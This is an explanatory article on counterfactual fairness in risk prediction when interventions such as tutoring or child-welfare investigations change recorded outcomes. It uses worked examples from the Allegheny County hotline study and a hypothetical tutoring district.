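# Counterfactual Fairness When Treatment Affects the Outcome

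## Predictions, treatments and fairness criteria: the background

Risk prediction tools estimate how likely a person is to have a bad outcome, to help someone decide whether to intervene. Doctors use them to predict hospital readmission, courts to predict reoffending, and child-welfare agencies to choose which hotline calls to investigate. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such tools work equally well for different groups, such as people of different race, sex or income. Its most common measures compare the predictions with what later happened to those people.

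That comparison is simple when nobody acts on the prediction, but in the settings above somebody does, usually hoping to change the outcome. If a tutor keeps a pupil from failing, the school's data show a pass, and an analyst who has only the grades cannot tell that the pupil was ever at risk of failing. Statisticians describe such situations using potential outcomes, a framework much older than the fairness literature.

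### A school deciding whom to tutor

A school district may have fewer tutors than struggling pupils. Schools in the United States already use early-warning systems, which predict from student data who is at risk academically so that schools can intervene (Education Week, 2024). A Harvard study of one large district, reported in the same article, found that the system had improved attendance, but not among low-income students. An intervention can therefore change outcomes in one group and leave them much the same in another.

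Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, used tutoring as their main example. Their symbols, slightly simplified, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tutoring case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Group | 0 or 1, for instance pupils from poorer and richer homes |
| D | Treatment or decision | 1 if the pupil gets a tutor, 0 if not |
| Y | Recorded outcome | 1 if the pupil fails, 0 if the pupil passes |
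| Y0 | Outcome without treatment | 1 if the pupil would fail without a tutor |
| Y1 | Outcome with treatment | 1 if the pupil would fail even with a tutor |
| S | Prediction | 1 if the tool flags the pupil as high risk, 0 if not |

Many tools produce a score between 0 and 1, and S is then the flag produced by applying a cut-off to that score. The value 1 always marks the bad outcome, so a "positive" is bad news, as in medical testing. The letter X stands for whatever else the school has measured, such as earlier grades and attendance.

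In the historical data, D is what teachers did in past years, perhaps before any tool existed. S will inform a future decision, and teachers may then follow the flag closely or hardly at all.

Notation varies between the original papers, so anyone who goes back to them will have to translate. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), Mitchell, Potash and colleagues complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". For example, the letter S stands for the treatment in Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the group in Carey and Wu's *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), and the risk score in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

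### Potential outcomes

Every pupil has both a Y0 and a Y1. Which of them the school gets to see depends on the decision:

Y = D × Y1 + (1 − D) × Y0

A tutored pupil might pass but would have failed without tutoring. In that case D = 1, Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0, so Y = 1 × 0 + (1 − 1) × 1 = 0, and the school records a pass.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) lists this equation among its assumptions and calls it consistency. It presumes that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes. This could fail in a classroom if a tutored pupil explained the lessons to a friend.

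Four invented pupils show what goes missing:

| Pupil | Y0 | Y1 | D | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paul | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The school sees only the last two columns. Ruth and Ines have identical records because both were tutored and passed, although only Ruth needed the tutor. Tom needed help as much as Ruth did and would have gained as much from it, but his record shows a failure and hers shows a pass.

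Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, which Holland named the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". His example was a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then sits a test. The school can learn the child's score under one programme but not both, because the child cannot live the same year twice. He contrasted this with a light switch, where flicking it up and down seems to reveal both outcomes. He pointed out that even this assumes the lamp does not go on and off by itself.

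Averages are easier to learn than individual effects. If some pupils have tutors and others do not, the outcomes of the tutored pupils give an estimate of the average of Y1, and those of the untutored pupils give an estimate of the average of Y0. The quality of these estimates depends on how pupils got tutors. Teachers tend to pick pupils they expect to struggle, so the untutored pupils are probably stronger to begin with, and their failure rate is a poor guide to how the tutored pupils would have done without tutors.

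A school deciding which pupils get tutors most needs to know the untreated risk, P(Y0 = 1 | X), which is the probability that a pupil with characteristics X would fail without one. A tool trained on the recorded outcome instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the risk of failure under whatever help such pupils used to get. The two risks can differ widely. In a simulation where Coston and colleagues set both potential outcomes themselves, 40 per cent of people would have had the bad outcome if untreated. A highly effective treatment reached 55 per cent of them, so the recorded rate was 17 per cent.

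### Error rates and three group criteria

A tool can go wrong in two ways. It can flag someone who turns out fine, or miss someone who does not. Analysts usually measure both against the recorded outcome, separately for each group a:

- False positive rate: FPR = P(S = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), the share of pupils with a recorded pass whom the tool had flagged.
- False negative rate: FNR = P(S = 0 | Y = 1, A = a), the share of pupils with a recorded failure whom the tool had missed.

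The true positive rate is 1 − FNR. Whether a false positive or a false negative hurts the person more depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova distinguished uses that give high-risk people a stricter penalty from uses that give them something closer to a benefit, such as a programme to reduce risk. For a defendant, a false positive can mean detention without cause. In the tutoring case, a false positive uses some of the school's tutor hours, while a false negative leaves a pupil without help.

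Most group criteria in the literature belong to one of three families. Each asks for some rate to be the same in both groups.

**Demographic parity** asks that the tool flag the same share of each group, whatever happens to the people later:

P(S = 1 | A = 0) = P(S = 1 | A = 1)

**Observational equalized odds** asks for the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group. Equivalently, among people with the same recorded outcome, the chance of a flag must not depend on group:

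P(S = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(S = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

**Predictive parity** starts from the flag and looks at the outcome. Among flagged people, the share with a recorded bad outcome, called the positive predictive value or PPV, must be the same in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1, A = 1)

These ideas are also called independence, separation and sufficiency. Sufficiency is slightly stricter than predictive parity as defined here because it also requires equal failure rates among people the tool did not flag.

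Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They argued for it partly because demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. For example, if 40 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other fail, a tool that flags exactly the pupils who fail will flag the groups at different rates. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, S = Y. They also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rate. They coded the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, as Y = 1. If 1 is the bad outcome instead, their guarantee for people who repay becomes a requirement of equal false positive rates.

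A decade later, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, still presents statistical parity (another name for demographic parity) and equalized odds as the constraints the field began with. Ferrara also criticises the habit of reducing an audit to one number and a fixed threshold.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose the district has 100 pupils in each group and the tool makes errors at equal rates.

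| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 40 | 20 |
| Failures that the tool flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Passes that the tool flagged | 6 | 8 |
| False negative rate | 10/40 = 25% | 5/20 = 25% |
| False positive rate | 6/60 = 10% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Share of group flagged | 36% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 30/36 = 83% | 15/23 = 65% |

Observational equalized odds holds exactly. Demographic parity and predictive parity both fail, and the tool has done nothing odd to bring this about. The groups differ in their base rate p, the share of people with the recorded bad outcome, and Chouldechova showed that the base rate ties the other quantities together:

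FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

By the equation, if two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. In the table, group 1 could match group 0's PPV of 83 per cent while keeping its own FNR only if its false positives fell from eight to three. Its false positive rate would then be 3.75 per cent, compared with 10 per cent.

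The result settled part of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants far more often than white ones. The tool's maker answered that it satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 people from Broward County, Florida, whom the tool had scored in 2013 and 2014. Recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent among black defendants and 39 per cent among white defendants. With base rates that far apart, both sides' figures could be correct.

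Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, so that about 30 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the bad outcome. They also required people with the same outcome to have the same average score in both groups. These conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true.

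Later work has not removed the conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50 and 30 per cent. At any shared cut-off on a calibrated score, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Lowering the other group's cut-off to 0.30 equalises the false positive rates at 26.9 per cent, but the two groups then face different cut-offs.

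D appears in none of these formulas, so they would give the same result for two districts with the same values of A, Y and S, even if one had tutored half its pupils and the other none. Hardt and colleagues called their criterion "oblivious" because checking it requires only the joint distribution of group, outcome and prediction. They referred to Y as the true outcome.

### Two questions called counterfactual

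A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Fairness researchers use the word for two separate questions, each about a different hypothetical change.

One question concerns the treatment: would this pupil fail without a tutor? It varies D and asks about the outcome. Coston and colleagues introduced fairness criteria of this kind in 2020, by putting Y0 where the standard definitions have Y. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires that

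P(S = 1 | Y0 = y, A = 0) = P(S = 1 | Y0 = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Replacing Y with Y0 changes which predictions count as errors. Suppose the tool flags Ruth, who then gets her tutor and passes. She is a false positive when measured against Y but a true positive when measured against Y0. Mishler and colleagues later developed a method for adjusting an existing tool to meet the new criterion, at least approximately.

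The other question is whether the tool's prediction about this pupil, S, would have been the same had she belonged to a different group, A. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) gave that name to the requirement that the prediction have the same distribution in both cases. They work out the counterfactual prediction with a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved background factors.

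Researchers disagree about whether the group question has an answer. Holland held that a cause must be something each unit could have been exposed to or not, so schooling could cause a test score but a pupil's race or gender could not. A structural causal model avoids this objection by stipulating in its equations what follows from a change in A, so anyone who accepts its answer must also accept those equations.

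Both uses are current. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) includes a survey that mentions both counterfactual equalized odds and measures of the effect of race on a recidivism score. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) addresses the group question approximately, using pairs of résumés. The base version and the variant in each pair represent the same applicant in different groups.

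A tool can satisfy counterfactual equalized odds and still violate counterfactual fairness. For example, a tool that predicts Y0 perfectly flags every pupil who would fail without a tutor and nobody else, in both groups, so it satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. But if some pupils in one group would fail without a tutor only because their group attended worse primary schools, the tool violates counterfactual fairness. Had those pupils belonged to the other group, their Y0 would have been 0 and the tool would not have flagged them. Kusner and colleagues similarly point out that even a perfect prediction of loan default is not counterfactually fair if group membership affects who defaults.

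## Checking whether past treatment changed the recorded outcome

The choice between Y and Y0 matters only if past treatment changed some people's outcomes. Before fitting any model, an analyst can usually find out whether treatment likely changed many people's outcomes and whether it changed more of them in one group than in the other.

### The check, step by step

1. Name the decision D that the prediction will inform, such as assigning a tutor.
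2. Describe what happens to people who do not get the treatment. This is the untreated baseline, and Y0 is the outcome under it.
3. Write down the date of the prediction and the date on which the outcome goes on record.
4. Find out who received the treatment between those dates.
5. Look for evidence, preferably from a randomised trial, that the treatment changes the outcome.
6. Compare treatment rates between groups and, if possible, how well the treatment works in each.

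If nobody received the treatment, or if it never changes the outcome, Y equals Y0. Otherwise the consistency equation shows how far apart the two are, on average, in group a:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(Y0 = 1 | A = a) − P(D = 1 | A = a) × E[Y0 − Y1 | D = 1, A = a]

The last factor is the average fall in the bad outcome among the group's treated members. In the simulation by Coston and colleagues, 40 per cent of each group would have had the bad outcome without treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but 40 per cent of one group received it and 71 per cent of the other. Their equations imply recorded rates of about 22 per cent in the less-treated group and 11 per cent in the other. Someone who saw only the recorded outcomes would conclude that the less-treated group had twice the need.

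Even when groups are treated at equal rates, treatment can distort a comparison of their error rates. Coston and colleagues also imagine a class that offers tutoring to boys and girls alike, but the tutor helps only the boys. A tool that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor then has a higher false positive rate for boys when measured against the recorded outcome, because some of the boys it flagged passed with the tutor's help.

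The baseline in step 2 usually includes some help. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a county where child protection workers either send an investigator to a reported family ("screen in") or do not ("screen out"). Some screened-out families still get a visit or an offer of voluntary services, while others never learn that anyone reported them. Y0 is therefore the outcome under whatever usually happens after a family is screened out.

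For some people, the past data contain no untreated baseline. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania must investigate every report of child abuse (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), so its records cannot show what happens to these children without an investigation. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, since nobody needs a risk score to make it.

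Step 3 guards against a problem that *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) describes, in which people start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. For example, a pupil may have no tutor in October, when the school runs its tool, and get one in January. An analyst who looks only at the October list will count her pass in June as an untreated outcome.

Sometimes the check stops at step 4 because treatment records are missing. Wisconsin ran a dropout warning system from 2012 to 2023 that gave educators risk scores for pupils in grades 6 to 9. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not systematically collect data on the help that schools gave in response. Without that data, it is hard to tell whether a pupil with a high risk score graduated because the score was wrong or because the school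 helped.

A randomised trial is the best evidence for step 5 because workers, like teachers choosing whom to tutor, tend to pick people at higher risk. Grimon and Mills ran a trial (N = 4,681) that randomised whether the teams choosing which families to investigate could see a risk score, rather than randomising the investigations themselves. When teams could see the score, hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 per cent, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Grimon and Mills take this as indirect evidence that well-targeted investigations reduce maltreatment. If they are right, child protection records contain many outcomes that the agency changed.

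An agency should repeat the check once a tool is in use, because treatment may now follow the tool's flags. Suppose a school that used to tutor nobody starts tutoring the pupils its tool flags. If the tutoring works, many flagged pupils pass and the tool looks less accurate than before. A tool can also keep looking accurate while its use harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner because they lose a treatment that would have helped them more than it helps the others, and the model still separates the two groups well.

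### Three faults in a label

Treatment is only one of the things that can go wrong with a recorded outcome, and the remedy for one fault may do nothing for another. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, sort out several such faults, including these three:

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment changed the outcome | A tutor prevented a failure | Estimate Y0 from comparable people who went untreated |
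| The outcome is missing after some decisions (selective labels) | A court learns about reoffending on bail only for defendants it releases | Use differences between lenient and strict decision-makers, or report bounds |
| The outcome is a poor proxy for what matters | A health system predicts a patient's costs instead of need | Find a better measure and test it |

Foster care placement has the selective-labels problem because a child can enter care only after an investigation. A child whose report was screened out has no placement on record, however dangerous the home. Coston and colleagues therefore used a new report to the hotline as the outcome in their own study, since a new report can be made whatever the county decided earlier.

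A record can also look complete when its outcome is uninformative. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover. The hospital records a death, but nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment, which is the relevant baseline here. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, found that 1,429 of 2,497 patients at one centre had outcomes of this kind because doctors limited treatment or another event, such as organ failure, intervened. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover largely learns to predict when doctors withdrew life support.

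Shen and colleagues instead used experts' estimates of each patient's chances. They compared models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not (0.5 is chance). Two models scored almost the same on patients with known outcomes, at 0.882 and 0.884. For the other patients, their predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 and 5 percentage points, respectively. The model closer to the experts also gave much less accurate probabilities for the patients with known outcomes, so it was not clearly better. The experts may be wrong too, but testing only on the known outcomes would not have shown how much the models differed in their agreement with the experts.

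The standard example of a poor proxy is a healthcare algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, as Zhang and Coston (2026) note in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*. Predicting what each patient would have cost without treatment would not have solved this, because the algorithm would still be predicting cost.

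### The Allegheny County study

In 2020 Coston and colleagues looked for the first of these faults in records of more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. Each call had over 1,000 features, including the type of allegation, workers' ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone associated with the call. D was 1 if the county screened the call in for investigation, which it did about half the time. Y was 1 if the child was re-referred, meaning the hotline received another report about the child within six months.

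They trained two models with the same method, random forests, which combine many decision trees. The recorded-risk model learned from all the calls and estimated P(Y = 1 | X). The untreated-risk model learned only from screened-out calls and estimated P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0), which equals the untreated risk if ignorability holds. Both could then score any call. Which one looked better depended on the evaluation:

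| Compared the predictions with | Better model |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | Recorded-risk model |
| Recorded outcomes of screened-out calls only | About equal |
| Estimated untreated outcomes of all calls | Untreated-risk model |

Whenever an investigation works, the untreated-risk model's high score for that child looks wrong when compared with the recorded outcome, just as flagging Ruth, the tutored pupil, did. Using only screened-out calls avoids this problem but leaves out the investigated half of the calls, where the recorded-risk model did worst. For the last comparison, Coston and colleagues used doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of who gets treatment.

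The untreated-risk model seemed to overestimate risk and to be poorly calibrated by race when compared with the recorded outcome, because the county investigated black families' cases more often. It was well calibrated for both black and white children when compared with estimated untreated outcomes, whereas the recorded-risk model underestimated risk for both groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) notes that treatment can also make a sound clinical model look as if it overestimates risk, so it measures calibration within patient groups against the untreated outcome, Y0.

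Zhang and Coston report newer figures from the same county data, with an overall re-referral rate of 25 per cent. They estimate that the rate would have been 30 per cent if the county had screened every call out and 20 per cent if it had screened every call in, an average reduction of ten points. With half the calls screened in, the equation above gives 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 25, provided that the reduction among investigated children matched the average.

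Coston and colleagues found evidence that a model of the recorded outcome underestimates risk among people whom treatment helped. They tried fairness adjustments only on simulated data, because base rates and error rates in the county data were already balanced by race. The county data therefore do not show such an adjustment going wrong.

Some of that evidence comes from social workers' later decisions. After screening a call in, they decide whether to offer the family services and whether to place the child outside the home. If they judge risk competently, screened-out children should have the lowest risk and placed children the highest. The untreated-risk model's scores followed this order. The recorded-risk model classified more cases as high-risk among the screened-out calls than in any other group.

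Coston and colleagues then considered using each model to choose which half of the calls to investigate. The untreated-risk model would have selected 73 per cent of the children whom social workers later placed outside the home. The recorded-risk model would have selected only about half of them, no better than picking calls at random. The gap was larger for families that went on to receive services.

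They also tested how well the scores, which came from models of re-referral, predicted the social workers' decisions:

| Decision | Recorded-risk model, AUROC | Untreated-risk model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Place the child outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Offer the family services | 0.40 | 0.63 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, with families that social workers chose for services tending to have lower recorded-risk scores than investigated families they did not choose. This is probably because services had worked for similar families in the past. Few of those families came back to the hotline, so the model learned to associate signs of need with low risk. Even the untreated-risk model was only a modest predictor, since its AUROC of 0.62 is not far above chance.

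### Why adding treatment as a feature did not help

In their simulation, Coston and colleagues trained a model on everyone and included D among the features so that it could account for treatment. The model still severely underestimated untreated risk for treated people.

The problem is that such a model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D). In the simulation, treatment cut everyone's risk to a tenth of its untreated level, so someone with an untreated risk of 50 per cent had a risk of 5 per cent with treatment. If that person's record has D = 1, the correct estimate is 5 per cent, which is no use for deciding whether the person needs the treatment. When the tool is in use, D does not exist yet, because the treatment decision comes after the score.

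The repair can work if the analyst sets D to 0 for everyone when making predictions. Zhang and Coston accept this as a valid way to estimate untreated risk, alongside training only on untreated people and reweighting untreated people to resemble the whole population. All three methods rely on ignorability and on having enough comparable untreated people. A single model must also be flexible enough to capture a treatment that helps some people more than others. In medicine, the general approach is called "prediction under intervention". *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* presents it as a remedy for predictions that change the care patients receive.

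Analysts who have an AI model write their code need to check for themselves whether past treatment changed the recorded outcome. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build a predictor of re-referral from artificial records resembling the county's. With no hint about the problem, none of the usable answers from the six older models used a suitable method, while 23 per cent of answers from the five newer ones did. In 57 per cent of the newer models' answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. The newer models' success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent when they were given a plain description of how screening might affect outcomes. The quickest way to check the code is to see which rows it trains on and what value of D it uses for prediction.

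### Doubts about the study

Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated children without an investigation. The untreated-risk model and the doubly robust evaluation both assume ignorability, so the evaluation cannot reveal that the assumption is wrong. A call screener may hear something worrying that never reaches the database. Then screened-out children are safer than investigated children with the same recorded features, and even the untreated-risk model will score the investigated children too low. Coston and colleagues argue that the data contain most of what screeners use.

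The comparisons with social workers' decisions are more independent, since the workers learned new facts by visiting the families. But these comparisons also depend on the workers having judged risk well. If workers were too quick to remove children from certain kinds of family, a model's predictions could match their decisions for the wrong reason.

Re-referral is also a proxy, and an investigation may change reporting as well as risk. Caseworkers and service providers who now visit a family may notice things that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm partly because many incidents of maltreatment never lead to a report. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) deals with this problem by allowing different recording errors with and without treatment. Applied to child welfare, the re-referral rate under decision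 t is

P(Yt = 1) = ht × (1 − βt) + (1 − ht) × αt

where ht is the share of children who suffer harm under that decision, βt is the share of harmed children whom nobody reports, and αt is the share of unharmed children whom somebody reports anyway.

Suppose an investigation cuts the share of children who suffer harm from 30 to 20 per cent. Harm leads to a new report 60 per cent of the time in families that are not investigated and 90 per cent of the time in families that are, and there are no false reports. The re-referral rate is 0.30 × 0.6 = 18 per cent without an investigation and 0.20 × 0.9 = 18 per cent with one. Judged by re-referrals, the investigation appears to have had no effect, although it protected a third of the children who would have suffered harm.

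This distortion has little effect on the untreated-risk model, because the model learns only from screened-out calls and not from the reporting rates of investigated families. Errors in reports about other families still affect it. If teachers or neighbours report one group more readily, that group will have a higher untreated risk of re-referral even when its children are no less safe, and correcting for treatment does not remove this bias.

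### The county's tool today

The county has its own model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which call screeners started using in August 2016. A second version followed in December 2018. The tool was built to predict a different outcome from both models in the study. Allegheny County DHS (2019) described the score as the likelihood that a child would later enter foster care, and an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center in 2022 specified a period of two years.

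Allegheny County DHS still presents the tool as in use. On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm and placement are different outcomes. If placement is still the target, the label has all three faults: it is missing for children the county never investigated, services may have prevented some placements, and a placement records an official decision rather than an injury.

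In an early evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a screen-out as accurate if no re-referral followed within two months. These measures describe what happened after each decision, but they cannot show what would have happened if the screener had decided the other way.

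The tool may now come up in court. In April 2026, NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of the tool, reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple. The couple allege that the county's child welfare agency took their child because of their disabilities. All the defendants are people, but NCCPR expects a trial to examine the algorithm too if the case does not settle.

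## Calculating who loses when error rates are equalised on the recorded outcome

The Allegheny County data cannot show that a fairness adjustment does harm, but Mishler and colleagues constructed a hypothetical example that can. In it, a school district adopts a tool that exactly satisfies observational equalized odds, and the group with greater need can end up with less of the help it needs than it had before.

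### The tutoring example

The district has a minority group (A = 0, 30 per cent of students) and a majority group (A = 1). In the years before the tool, teachers decided who got a tutor. Three quantities describe each group in those years:

| Quantity | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Need rate, P(Y0 = 1 given A): share who would fail without a tutor | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Opportunity rate, P(D = 1 given Y0 = 1 and A): share of students in need who had a tutor | 0.6 | 0.4 |
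| Share of the other students who had a tutor | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A fourth quantity, q, is the chance that tutoring turns a failure into a pass. Mishler and colleagues call it the intervention strength, keep it equal in the two groups and vary it from 0 to 1. Tutoring never causes anyone to fail.

The new tool flags 80 per cent of recorded failures and 10 per cent of recorded passes in both groups. A student in need who had no tutor, or whose tutor could not help, has a recorded failure, so the tool flags her with probability 0.8. A student in need whose tutor succeeded, such as Ruth, can be called rescued (Y0 = 1 but Y = 0). She has a recorded pass, so the tool flags her with probability 0.1.

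The rescue rate r is the share of a group's students in need whom tutoring rescued, which is the opportunity rate times q. The share of students in need whom the tool flags, or counterfactual true positive rate (cTPR), is then

cTPR = 0.8 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × r = 0.8 − 0.7 × r

For the minority r = 0.6q, so the cTPR is 0.8 − 0.42q. For the majority r = 0.4q, so it is 0.8 − 0.28q.

| q | Minority cTPR | Majority cTPR | Gap |
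|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.695 | 0.730 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.590 | 0.660 | 0.070 |
| 0.8 | 0.464 | 0.576 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.520 | 0.140 |

As tutoring becomes more effective, the tool misses more of the students who need it, and this harms the minority more. The false positive rate measured against Y0 stays at 0.1 in both groups, because a student who would have passed without tutoring always has a recorded pass. The groups therefore differ only in how often the tool misses students who need tutoring.

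Now suppose the school hands its decisions to the tool and tutors exactly the students it flags, so that D = S. The minority's opportunity rate becomes 0.8 − 0.42q, which is below the old 0.6 whenever q exceeds about 0.48. The majority's never falls below 0.52, compared with 0.4 before. These are the numbers for q = 0.8, per 1,000 students in each group:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Students in need | 400 | 200 |
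| Students in need who had a tutor | 240 | 80 |
| Rescued students | 192 | 64 |
| Recorded failures | 208 | 136 |
| Recorded failures that the tool flags | 166.4 | 108.8 |
| Rescued students that the tool flags | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| All students in need that the tool flags | 185.6 | 115.2 |
| Other students that the tool flags | 60 | 80 |

Under the tool, the number of minority students in need who get a tutor would fall from 240 to about 186, while the number of majority students in need who get one would rise from 80 to about 115.

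District totals would hide the minority's loss. If next year's students resemble this year's, a district of 10,000 students would see recorded failures drop from 1,576 to about 1,509 and would need fewer tutors, so the tool would look like a success. Splitting the failures by group would show that they had risen from 208 to about 252 per 1,000 in the minority and fallen from 136 to about 108 per 1,000 in the majority.

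### Separating the gap from the fall

The gap between the groups equals 0.7 times the difference in their rescue rates and does not depend on their need rates. If teachers had reached the same share of students in need in each group, the gap would be zero, even though one group had twice the need of the other.

A second cause of the fall below the old level is that the tool assigns less tutoring. Teachers tutored 42 per cent of minority students (240 in need and 180 others per 1,000), while the tool flags about 25 per cent. For the majority, the figures are 24 and about 20 per cent. The tool does target tutoring more accurately than the teachers did. Among minority students, 76 per cent of those it flags are in need, compared with 57 per cent of those the teachers chose.

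To see how much the cut in tutoring places matters, suppose the school still tutors 42 per cent of the minority and 24 per cent of the majority, taking everyone the tool flags and filling the remaining places by lottery within each group. The school would then tutor about 235 minority students in need, close to the old 240, and about 120 majority students in need, up from 80. So the cut in tutoring explains most of the minority's absolute loss. But even without the cut, better targeting doesn't benefit the minority, while it reaches 50 per cent more majority students in need.

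The harm also depends on the flags replacing the teachers' judgement. If teachers followed the tool for a random half of students and their old practice for the rest, 53 per cent of minority students in need would have a tutor. If the school tutored flagged students as well as those the teachers chose, no group would lose, but it would have to hire more tutors.

Measuring against Y0 would not remove every risk of this kind. A tool that found 55 per cent of the students in need in each group would have no gap but would still leave the minority below its old 60 per cent. Counterfactual equalized odds compares groups only with each other, and not with how they fared before.

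### Whether the tool can recognise rescued students

The derivation assumes that S carries no further information about Y0 once group and recorded outcome are known, so rescued students have the same 10 per cent chance of a flag as students who never needed a tutor. Mishler and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that it would hold if S were a very good predictor of Y.

This is a strong assumption because tools usually rely on facts from before the tutoring, such as earlier grades, and on those facts Ruth may look much more like a student who failed than like Ines, who was never at risk. But a tool trained on the recorded outcome can learn that students like Ruth tend to get tutors and pass. The recorded-risk model in Allegheny County learned something similar and tended to give lower scores to families whom social workers later chose for services.

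Let f be the share of rescued students whom the tool flags. At q = 0.8 the two rates become

minority: 0.416 + 0.48 × f

majority: 0.544 + 0.32 × f

With f = 0.3 in both groups, the rates are 56 per cent for the minority and 64 per cent for the majority. The gap shrinks from 11 points to 8, but the minority's rate is still below its old 60 per cent. The tool can flag only 10 per cent of recorded passes, so flagging rescued students leaves fewer flags for students who would have passed anyway. It now flags 3.6 per cent of those students in the minority and 8.4 per cent in the majority, which is a new inequality.

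For the minority to keep its old opportunity rate, f would have to reach 38 per cent. The tool flags about 79 of the 792 minority students recorded as passing, and about 74 of those flags would have to fall on the 192 rescued students, leaving five or six for the 600 who never needed help. Very few tools could separate two groups with identical recorded outcomes that well, so the minority's loss under D = S does not depend much on the assumption.

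The comparison between groups is less certain. If the tool recognised rescued students in the minority but hardly ever in the majority, the gap could close or even reverse. The recorded error rates can't rule this out.

### When parity on the recorded outcome carries over

Coston and colleagues asked when, in general, equality between groups on the recorded outcome, Y, guarantees equality on the untreated outcome, Y0. They proved three theorems, one each for base rates, predictive parity and equalized odds. In each, groups that are equal on Y are also equal on Y0 if and only if a particular balance condition holds.

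For base rates, suppose the recorded bad outcome is equally common in every group. Then the untreated bad outcome is equally common too exactly when, for each group a,

P(Y1 = 1, D = 1) − P(Y1 = 1, D = 1 | A = a) = P(Y0 = 1) × [P(D = 1 | Y0 = 1) − P(D = 1 | Y0 = 1, A = a)]

The left side compares the whole population with group a on the share of people who were treated but still had the bad outcome. The right side compares them on the chance that a person in need got treatment, scaled by how common need is. When recorded base rates are equal, the condition means that treatment lowered the rate of the bad outcome by the same number of percentage points in each group.

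Suppose that tutoring always works. Then nobody with a tutor fails, the left side is zero, and the condition holds only if teachers reached the same share of students in need in each group. If group 0 has a need rate of 40 per cent and teachers reached half of those students, its recorded failure rate is 20 per cent. If group 1 has a need rate of 25 per cent and teachers reached a fifth of those students, its recorded failure rate is also 20 per cent, even though its need rate is much lower.

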